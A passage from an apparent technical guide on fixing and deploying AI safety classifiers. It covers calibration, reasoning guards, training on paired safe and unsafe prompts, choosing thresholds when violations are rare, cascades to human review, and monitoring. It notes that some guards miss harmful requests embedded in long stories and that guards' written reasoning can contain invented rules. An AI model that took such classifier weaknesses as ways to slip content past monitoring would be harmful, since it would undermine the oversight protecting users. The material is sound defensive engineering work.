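| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5 times |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0 times |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8 times |

When Llama is 99% confident in a verdict, a temperature of 9 lowers that confidence to about 62%. The lower figure is better calibrated, but Llama still flags 85% of benign items. OLMo had nearly the lowest calibration error before scaling and still missed more than half of the harmful items, so good calibration doesn't imply that a classifier's errors are acceptable.

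Temperature scaling is useful when people or programs act on the confidence score, for example to decide which requests go to human review. It can change verdicts at thresholds other than 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, the request whose score fell from 99% to 62% would now pass, so the operator has to rescale the threshold along with the scores. Calibration methods that also add a constant to the log-odds, such as Platt scaling, can change verdicts even at 0.5, because the constant can push a score across the threshold.

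### Reasoning before the verdict

Letting a model reason before it answers may improve a poor ranking. Safety-Flag includes R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama 3.1 8B model on reasoning written by its much larger R1. When Hu had this model reason before each decision, it flagged 17% of benign items and missed 21% of harmful ones. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones. J was 0.63 for the distilled model and 0.08 for the ordinary one.

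The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because distillation changed the model as well as the procedure. Running the distilled model without reasoning would help separate the two. Much of the improvement may also come from removing label bias. Swapping the answer letters alone had raised the ordinary model's J from 0.05 to 0.52 on three of the seven benchmarks. An operator with an over-flagging model should try that swap before adding reasoning to every request.

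OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares its reasoning guards with the general gpt-oss models they came from. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once. The two guards labeled 46.3% and 43.6% of texts correctly under every policy, against 32.5% and 32.1% for the general models. On two public moderation sets, the guards' F1 was 2.5 to 4.2 points higher. The general models also reason, so these gains come from training to apply a written policy and don't measure the benefit of reasoning. OpenAI doesn't report false positive and false negative rates separately.

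The same document says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform these guards. It also warns that their written reasoning may contain invented content, including rules that don't match the policy in the prompt. An operator can use the reasoning to investigate a verdict, but it isn't reliable evidence of why the model flagged a request.

Reasoning can make a wrong verdict more confident. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) describes a safe input for which the probability of "unsafe" keeps rising as the model reasons, until the model flags it. In that study, reasoning generally improved AUROC, but answering without it worked better when the false-positive rate had to stay below 1%. In LatchBio's biology test, gpt-oss-safeguard reasoned from a written biosecurity policy and still flagged legitimate tasks about as often as threats.

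When a model reasons before it answers, its scores may also be too extreme for an operator to adjust the threshold usefully. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested guards for images and text and found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave only a label had scores spread out enough for an operator to move the threshold.

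The other drawback is delay. The figures below come from *REALGUARD*, which measured delay per input in batches of eight. In the Qwen3Guard rows, the label "controversial" counts as safe.

| Guard | How it reaches a verdict | F1 on requests | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Label only | 68.8 | 29 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Label only | 80.7 | 33 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Label only | 83.7 | 64 ms |
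| GuardReasoner 8B | Written reasoning, then labels | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD 8B | Reasoning in hidden states, then labels | 82.8 | 57 ms |

GuardReasoner 8B scores about the same as the smallest Qwen3Guard and takes 24 times as long. REALGUARD starts from GuardReasoner and replaces its written reasoning with a few updates to the model's internal state. It is faster and slightly more accurate, which suggests that a guard can keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. This comparison comes from REALGUARD's own paper, but the paper's table ranks Qwen3Guard 8B first on requests.

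If a general-purpose model ranks harmful and harmless inputs poorly, letting it reason before it classifies is worth testing because this needs no training. The test should compare recall with and without reasoning at the false-positive rate the operator can accept, since a higher AUROC may not mean higher recall at that rate.

### Training on hard negatives and balanced languages

If a classifier responds to alarming words or to an unfamiliar script, new training data can teach it to better distinguish harmful text from harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes in unusual detail how to build such data. It covers two guards that Astroware AI released in July 2026, which have 0.8 and 4 billion parameters and are built on Qwen3.5 models.

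The data starts from written policies, 29 for kinds of harm and 17 for harmless topics. For each narrow kind of harm, the policy lists words that appear in both harmful and legitimate requests, and the legitimate requests that a guard is most likely to mistake for harmful ones. Under arson, for example, the shared words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the legitimate requests include those about fire investigation.

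A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart on the same topic, using the same vocabulary where possible. Only the purpose changes, for instance from setting a fire to investigating one. Astroware also applied the same disguises, such as role-play and encoded text, to both prompts, so that the classifier would not learn to treat a disguise as a sign of harm.

The finished set has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a particular policy, and 17% are other harmless prompts. A guard that flags a question about arson investigation needs harmless examples close to the policy, while one that flags everyday requests needs more ordinary prompts.

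Two failures during development show why the balance between languages matters. In an early version, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard learned to flag non-Latin scripts. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. In another version, harmless translations dominated the data, and the guard caught fewer harmful prompts in English. The final version translates both halves of each pair and limits how many prompts each language contributes.

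The 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven English benchmarks, with 4.3% false positives and 9.5% misses. The best of the other guards, PolyGuard 7B, averaged 87.0. Part of this lead may come from familiarity with the benchmarks, because Astroware took example prompts from the training portions of four of the seven, though it kept the test portions out. The Qwen3Guard scores in the comparison also match that model's strict mode. In loose mode, its 4-billion-parameter version does about as well as HaloGuard on ToxicChat.

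The HaloGuard report gives conflicting error rates for the larger model. One table lists a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, while another lists 3.5% and 9.6%. The average F1 is about 92 either way, but it is unclear which kind of error the extra parameters reduce.

Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of the guards' apparent errors. It judged that the benchmark label was wrong in 77% of the missed violations but in only 3% of the false flags. Correcting those labels lowers the smaller guard's miss rate to 3.1% and its false-positive rate to 3.2%. Some corrections are hard to dispute, such as relabelling "Tell me a joke about men" as safe. But Astroware judged the labels by its own policies and did not look for wrong labels that had counted in its guards' favour, so the corrected rates are probably too low.

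Results in other languages are much worse. The table shows results from a separate multilingual test, with J calculated from the smaller guard's published rates.

| Languages | 0.8B: false-positive / miss rate | J | 4B: false-positive / miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% / 0.3% | 0.78 | 16.1% / 0.3% |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% / 1.0% | 0.83 | 12.7% / 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% / 1.4% | 0.76 | 17.6% / 1.9% |
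| Arabic script | 22.9% / 2.0% | 0.75 | 17.8% / 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% / 8.7% | 0.29 | 52.6% / 12.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% / 5.8% | 0.26 | 60.7% / 9.3% |

A table in *HaloGuard 1.0* shows that English prompts in this test have a false-positive rate of 22.1%, about the same as Chinese or Arabic prompts. For most languages, then, the problem seems to be the test's harder prompts or an unsuitable threshold. The paper's text compares the other language groups' rates with the 4.3% from the English benchmarks instead, and concludes that every other group is over-flagged more. By the equal-width formula, a better threshold could raise J to about 0.92 in English but only to about 0.41 in the Indic languages, where the guard also has a weaker signal.

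The data doesn't support Astroware's claim that the Indic and Southeast Asian results are partly due to a low share of harmful examples in those languages. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean group has an even lower share (25%, compared with 29% and 30%) but far fewer false flags. The cause remains unknown. The table has no results for the seven African languages in the training data.

There was also no experiment that removed only the paired prompts, so their contribution to the English results is uncertain. The method is still sensible to copy on a small scale. An operator whose policy forbids access to session cookies could pair each violating request with a compliant one, such as a question about how session cookies work. Training is fairly cheap. The smaller guard took eight hours on two H100 GPUs and the larger one took 31, though writing and checking more than a million prompts adds to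 the cost.

HaloGuard was trained on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, and Astroware suggests splitting longer requests into overlapping windows and flagging the whole request if any window is flagged. False positives accumulate across windows, as they do when many policies are checked separately. With a false-positive rate of 4.3% per window and independent errors, a harmless document split into four windows would have a 16% chance of being flagged.

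### Replacing the model

Replacing the model can be quicker than retraining it, especially if the policy covers common harms that existing guards are trained to detect. Besides WildGuard 7B, Aegis 7B was the only guard Hu found in Safety-Flag with both error rates below 20%. It flagged 19% of benign items and missed 17% of harmful ones. Like WildGuard, it had been trained on data related to one of the benchmarks.

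Much smaller guards are also available, such as the 0.3-billion-parameter encoder described in *GLiGuard*. An encoder reads the whole request at once and scores each possible label, whereas a generative guard writes its verdict token by token. GLiGuard's labels are part of its input, so an operator can choose which of its checks to run.

Its developer, Fastino Labs, reports accuracy close to that of much larger guard models. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) retested it in *Opir* alongside their own rival encoders. The table compares the model with Qwen3Guard 8B. The *Opir* average covers the four datasets that best match request screening.

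| Measure | GLiGuard 0.3B | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, five prompt sets (Fastino) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| F1, four prompt sets (Stepanov and Smechov) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Delay at 1,024 tokens (Fastino) | 73 ms | 486 ms |
| Delay at 1,024 tokens (Stepanov and Smechov) | 29 ms | 91 ms |
| Requests per second at 1,024 tokens (Stepanov and Smechov) | 43 | 65 |

The accuracy gap is small in both tests, but the encoder's speed advantage depends on the software that runs the larger model. When Stepanov and Smechov ran Qwen3Guard on vLLM, a program for serving language models efficiently, it handled more requests per second than GLiGuard. An operator choosing an encoder for speed should measure both models with the software they will use. The encoder needs less memory whichever model is faster.

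GLiGuard's default rule flags a prompt if either its safety check or its harm-category check finds a problem. Fastino chose this rule because it gives the best average F1, 87.7 compared with 87.0 for the safety check alone. But the improvement comes from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, where false flags are impossible because every prompt is harmful. On the three sets that also contain safe prompts, the default rule lowers average F1 from 82.0 to 80.6. The safety check alone is a better starting point for an operator worried about over-flagging.

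Some of GLiGuard's false flags show that it classifies short or figurative text poorly. It labelled "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hateful. It also missed harmful requests embedded in long fictional stories.

Even smaller encoders can end up flagging almost everything. Opir-edge, with a 32-million-parameter base, had a macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 0.90 on WildGuard's prompts but only 0.04 on a test of jailbreaks in ToxicChat. Jailbreaks are rare in that set, so a model that never flagged anything would score close to 0.5. A score of 0.04 means Opir-edge flagged roughly 95% or more of the ordinary prompts, unless the evaluation program mishandled its labels.

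Encoders are less suitable for a private policy, such as a company's rules about trade secrets, unless the operator can train them on it. Training a small classifier is a good option if the operator has enough labelled requests. Chen's 322-million-parameter model learned to separate legal inquiries from attacks this way, and OpenAI recommends considering a dedicated classifier for complex risks. An operator with few labels is better off starting with a larger general model or a guard that accepts written policies.

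### Choosing the first repair

Adding reasoning, training further or switching models changes the distribution of scores, so the operator has to choose the threshold again after each change. The final measurements should use labelled requests not used in the repair. Each time, the operator should record recall, the false-positive rate, the number of unreadable outputs and the delay, along with the measurements in the last column.

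| Diagnosis | First repair | Measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant answers, but a good AUROC | Move the threshold | Recall and false-positive rate, with intervals |
| Many verdicts change when the labels are swapped | Average the scores from both label orders | Flip rate, share flagged and J |
| Label bias, but no labelled requests | Contextual or batch calibration, as a stopgap | Both error rates on about 100 newly labelled requests |
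| Acceptable verdicts, but too much confidence | Temperature scaling | Calibration error, and a check that no verdict changed |
| General model with an AUROC near 0.5 | Reasoning before the verdict, then a guard model if that fails | AUROC, and recall at the permitted false-positive rate |
| False flags on alarming words | Training on paired safe and unsafe requests | False flags on hard negatives, and misses on their unsafe counterparts |
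| Many more errors in one language | A separate threshold if the ranking is good there, otherwise more safe and unsafe examples | Both error rates in every language |
| One kind of violation nearly always missed | A guard whose policy covers it, or training on labelled examples | Recall for each policy, and the overall false-positive rate |

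## Setting the classifier for traffic in which violations are rare

A repaired classifier can do well on a test set that is half violations and still be useless in deployment, where violations may make up 1% or less of requests. Even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same, most of its flags can be false because compliant requests far outnumber violations.

### Precision at low prevalence

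Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on prevalence. If p is the prevalence and FPR the false-positive rate, then

precision = p·recall / (p·recall + (1 − p)·FPR).

Gemma-2-9B had a recall of 92.5% and a false-positive rate of 27.2% in Safety-Flag, so on a balanced test set 77% of its flags would be right. If the same model checked 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 were violations, it would flag about 92 of the violations and 2,690 of the 9,900 compliant requests. Only 3.3% of its flags would then be right, or about 29 false flags for every violation it caught.

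The ratio of right flags to wrong ones shows where the loss comes from:

right flags / wrong flags = (recall / FPR) · (p / (1 − p)).

The first factor depends on the classifier and the second on the traffic. Going from a balanced test to 1% prevalence cuts the second factor from 1 to 1/99. For half the flags to be right, recall must then be 99 times the false-positive rate, so a classifier with Gemma's recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. At 0.1% prevalence, the defence would need a false-positive rate of 0.1% to reach about the same precision.

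*Railz*, a guard with fewer than a billion parameters, shows a drop of this kind on real test sets. Its model card reports an F1 of 76% on Aegis, where about half the prompts are violations, but a precision of only 14% and a recall of 55% on ToxicChat. If about 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are violations, as other published results imply, Railz flags roughly a quarter of the compliant ones. At 1% prevalence, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%.

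Prevalence also changes what a calibrated score means. If a classifier's scores are calibrated on a balanced set, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the request is a violation. At 1% prevalence, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. An operator can correct for this by subtracting ln((1 − p)/p) from the log-odds of every score, where p is the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, the amount to subtract is 4.6.

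### Comparing the cost with never flagging

Hu combines the two kinds of error into an average cost per request:

R = (1 − p)·FPR + p·λ·miss rate.

Here λ is the weight given to a miss relative to a false flag. If an operator would accept ten wrongly flagged requests to stop one violation, λ is 10. Hu used this formula to find which general model had the lowest weighted error at five levels of prevalence and three values of λ. OLMo-2-7B, which flags little, had the lowest in five of the 15 combinations, and prevalence was 10% or less in all five.

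That comparison leaves out the option of running no classifier. Never flagging has no false positives and misses every violation, so its expected loss is p·λ. At a prevalence of 1% and a λ of 10, that is 0.10, compared with 0.15 for OLMo. Never flagging has a lower expected loss than OLMo in all five combinations.

A classifier is worth running when its cost is below p·λ. Because the miss rate is one minus recall, this condition simplifies to (1 − p)·FPR < p·λ·recall, or

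recall / FPR > (1 − p) / (p·λ).

In other words, λ must exceed the number of false flags per violation caught. At 1% prevalence and a λ of 10, recall must be at least 9.9 times the false-positive rate. The table applies this test to some of Hu's results. The figures for the three guards exclude the Ethics benchmark, so they are not strictly comparable with those for the general models.

| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall / FPR | Precision at 1% | Cost at 1%, λ = 10 | λ needed at 1% |
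|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.5% | 27.2% | 3.4 | 3.3% | 0.277 | 29 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.9% | 9.8% | 4.7 | 4.5% | 0.151 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91.3% | 18.6% | 4.9 | 4.7% | 0.193 | 20 |
| WildGuard 7B | 89.1% | 13.1% | 6.8 | 6.4% | 0.141 | 15 |
| *Never flags* | *0%* | *0%* | – | – | *0.100* | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 49.8% | 3.8% | 13.1 | 11.7% | 0.088 | 7.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.5% | 4.8% | 13.6 | 12.1% | 0.082 | 7.3 |

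Only ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 do better than never flagging, although ShieldGemma misses half of all violations. WildGuard has the highest Youden's J in the table but does worse under the cost formula than having no classifier. This happens because J weights the two error rates equally, which matches the cost formula only when λ equals (1 − p)/p, or 99 at this prevalence. J is therefore a poor way to choose between working classifiers when violations are rare.

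Even a guard with good test results can be little better than no guard when violations are rare. Wu and colleagues report that PolyGuard 8B, which had an F1 of 0.91 in TRACE, flagged 9.1% of safe prompts there and missed 9.6% of unsafe ones. At 1% prevalence and a λ of 10, its expected loss would be 0.0998, almost the same as that of never flagging.

These expected losses are for each classifier at its default threshold, and a higher threshold can change the result. If the scores of violations and compliant requests follow normal curves of equal width, expected loss is lowest when the classifier flags only requests whose scores are at least (1 − p)/(p·λ) times as likely among violations as among compliant requests. A classifier with a d′ of 2, close to Gemma's, would then have a recall of 44%, a false-positive rate of 1.6% and an expected loss of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for never flagging.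 With a d′ of 0.4, the best threshold is so high that the classifier would flag practically nothing, so flagging nothing can be the best use of a weak classifier when violations are rare.

### When one miss is too many

The cost formula adds up errors as if each miss did the same harm. That is reasonable for nuisances such as spam, but not when a single miss could be catastrophic. If a classifier has a recall of 99% and there are 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a recall of about 99.95%. To show this recall with 95% confidence, an operator would need to test the classifier on about 5,800 violations without a miss. An attacker who can reword a request and try again makes the problem worse.

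Raising λ does not solve this. At 1% prevalence, once λ exceeds about 960, flagging every request has a lower expected loss than using Gemma-2-9B at its default threshold, so the formula again selects a degenerate classifier. A better approach is to set a maximum acceptable miss rate and choose the classifier with the fewest false flags among those that meet it. If none does, the operator needs another safeguard, such as denying the main system access to the dangerous tool or file.

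The harm from false flags isn't always proportional to their number either. A team that can review 200 requests a day can handle 100 false flags, but 2,700 would leave most of the queue unread, including the real violations in it. The harm also depends on what a flag triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that more false alarms may be justified when a flag triggers a callback before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the classifier's inputs.

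### False flags on ordinary traffic

When violations are rare, precision depends so heavily on the false-positive rate that an operator has to measure that rate on ordinary requests. *PGuard*, published by a team at Alibaba in November 2026, describes a small add-on that reads the main model's internal activations instead of running a separate guard model. The paper compares the add-on's false-positive rate with those of other guards on benign requests from Alpaca, which contains simple instructions, and WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations.

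| Guard | Alpaca requests flagged | WildChat requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.62% | 5.5% |
| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B (one of three versions) | 0.37% | 7.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.24% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 0.43% | 13.0% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.55% | 15.0% |

The choice of benign requests affects precision more than the choice of guard does. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of violations at 1% prevalence, its precision would be 68% with the false-positive rate measured on Alpaca and 6.5% with the rate measured on WildChat. WildChat is closer to what a public chatbot receives, but Alibaba doesn't explain how it selected the benign conversations, so some of the flagged requests may be real violations. Alibaba also tuned PGuard's thresholds on validation data while running Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which favours its own product.

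In November 2026, the chip designer Exstill also published a comparison of its own Polyglot-DC guards with four public ones (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026, *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*). The held-out benign items came from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and from the thousand hardest prompts in OR-Bench, a similar set.

| Guard | PHTest flagged | OR-Bench hard prompts flagged | F1, English prompts |
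|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.6% | 75.8 |
| Polyglot-DC2 4B | 9.8% | 7.2% | 88.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 17.8% | 90.5% | 86.3 |
| Polyglot-DC1 1.7B | 20.0% | 14.9% | 88.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 23.8% | 82.2% | 89.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 29.2% | 72.7% | 88.1 |

These rates measure how guards handle hard negatives, and they would greatly overstate the false flags on most ordinary traffic. Rates reported under the same benchmark name can also differ widely. Alibaba's OR-Bench figure for Qwen3Guard 8B is 7.7%, less than a tenth of Exstill's figure for the 4B version on the hardest prompts.

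Large providers report much lower rates on their own traffic. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic reported this figure for its own policy and users, so it doesn't show that a small open guard would do as well.

A small test on benign prompts can't establish a very low false-positive rate. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, the models that flagged none of 125 benign prompts could have a false-positive rate as high as 2.9%, the upper limit of the 95% interval. At 1% prevalence, that rate would limit precision to about 26% even with perfect recall. By the same method, lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 benign prompts with none flagged.

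The benign requests used to set the threshold must also match the mix of benign requests the classifier will receive. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activations. One monitor, whose threshold was set on harmless prompts containing alarming words, flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The safest source of benign requests is a random sample of the operator's own traffic, with any violations removed by hand.

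### Sending uncertain requests to a larger model or a person

A second check can remove many false flags without slowing down most requests. In a cascade, a small classifier screens every request, and a larger model or a person reviews the ones it flags. If Gemma-2-9B did the screening at 1% prevalence, it would send 28% of requests to the reviewer. A reviewer that confirmed 90% of the violations and 5% of the false flags would raise precision from 3.3% to 38%. The gain could be smaller in practice, because the compliant requests that the first classifier wrongly flags are often the ones the reviewer is most likely to wrongly confirm.

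Overall recall would fall from 92.5% to 83%, because the reviewer would clear some real violations and never see those that Gemma passed. Alibaba found the same limit when it used YuFeng-XGuard to review what PGuard flagged. On a jailbreak test, precision rose from 95.2% to 98.3%, but recall stayed at 95.2%. Judging from these percentages, the test had only 62 violations and the reviewer removed two of three false flags. A larger test on harmless Alpaca responses gives stronger evidence that review reduces false flags, as the share blocked fell from 0.215% to 0.056%. Because the reviewer can't recover violations that the first classifier passes, the first classifier needs a low threshold, even if it produces many false flags.

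An operator can also send the requests the first classifier is least certain about for a second check, to catch violations it would otherwise pass. Hu tested this by ranking each model's answers by confidence and handing the least confident half to a human reviewer. The table shows the error rate on the answers that remained automatic. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the share of all errors that reached the reviewer. A randomly chosen half would contain 50% of the errors on average.

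| Model | Error rate, all automatic | 80% automatic | 50% automatic | Errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |

Sending uncertain cases to review helped every model, but least where it was most needed. OLMo was still wrong on a quarter of its most confident answers, although its calibration error was among the lowest. Llama was often confidently wrong about benign items, where its confidence and accuracy differed by 73 points on average. If a model is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers, sending its uncertain cases to review is no better than choosing cases at random. Temperature scaling can't fix this,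 because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

The same confidence level may also correspond to different error rates on different kinds of content. When Hu chose the least confident half within each benchmark separately, OLMo's remaining error rate fell to 19.3%. An operator may therefore need a separate review cutoff for each kind of traffic. Confidence can be misleading in guards too. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard's few false flags on benign prompts had an average confidence of about 78% to 81%, so a rule that reviewed only verdicts below 70% could easily miss them.

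Hu's ranking also treats both kinds of error alike, whereas an operator usually considers a miss worse. Let q be the calibrated probability, at the real prevalence, that a request is a violation. Passing the request has an expected cost of q·λ and flagging it costs 1 − q. If a review costs c and the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest option when

c/λ < q < 1 − c.

With a λ of 10 and a review that costs a fifth as much as a false flag, review has the lowest expected cost when the probability of a violation is between 2% and 80%. Even a request with only a 5% chance of being a violation is better reviewed than passed, because passing it has an expected cost of 0.5 and reviewing it costs 0.2.

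Another option is to predict which requests need the larger model without relying on the small one's confidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues propose this for guards in *SafeRoute*, after observing that only a small fraction of inputs need the larger model. *Is Escalation Worth It?* compared the two approaches on general language-model tasks. A simple router that chose a model in advance beat the best cascade on four of five datasets, mainly because a cascade runs the small model even on requests it then sends to the larger one.

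In October 2026, the nonprofit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) and the company Musubi published a guide to choosing open safety models. It treats a cascade as one option among several, and covers thresholds, escalation and when a single model is better. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) lists the guide's four questions for selecting a model: how accurate it is on the operator's policy, what it costs at the operator's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the operator can steer it when the policy changes. Musubi co-wrote the guide to mark the launch of its own 1.7-billion-parameter model, PolicyLM, so the questions are more useful than any preference the guide shows for particular products.

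### What to monitor in service

The daily flag rate is the easiest figure to collect. If a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% checks 100,000 requests a day, 1% of them violations, it flags 5.85% of requests, and chance would move that figure by only about 0.15 points. If violations doubled, the flag rate would rise to 6.7%. If the false-positive rate doubled instead, it would rise to 10.8%. A large jump is therefore more likely to come from a change in compliant traffic, the prompt or the model than from a rise in violations. Running a fixed set of labelled requests through the live system every day helps to tell these causes apart, because any change in the verdicts on those requests must come from the system.

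The flag rate is almost useless for estimating missed violations, so someone also has to label a sample of passed requests. In this example, the classifier passes 94,150 requests a day, and only 100 of them are violations. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. Even if the sample contained none, there could still be as many as about 360 misses a day, and recall could be as low as 71%.

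Reviewers can find missed violations more efficiently by labelling more of the passed requests that received high scores. If they label 500 of the 5,000 highest-scoring passes and find six violations, they can estimate that the whole group contains about 60. They should also label some low-scoring passes, because a classifier like OLMo can be confident when it misses a violation. Requests on which models disagree are also worth labelling. ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) describes an October 2026 workshop where participants planned to run the same rules and examples through several open models and examine where the verdicts differed. Each participant was asked to bring three to five examples, which can expose an ambiguous rule but are far too few to estimate an error rate.

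Reviewers should also label a sample of flagged requests to measure precision directly, and should break down every figure by language and by policy. The smaller HaloGuard flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts and 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages on the same test. If 2% of an operator's compliant requests were in Indic languages and the rest in English, the overall false-positive rate would be 23.0%, less than one percentage point above the English rate. Small groups like this need their own samples, because a random sample of 1,000 compliant requests would include only about 20 in Indic languages. Rarely broken policies also need their own samples, and the fixed daily set may be the only source of enough violations to measure recall for them.
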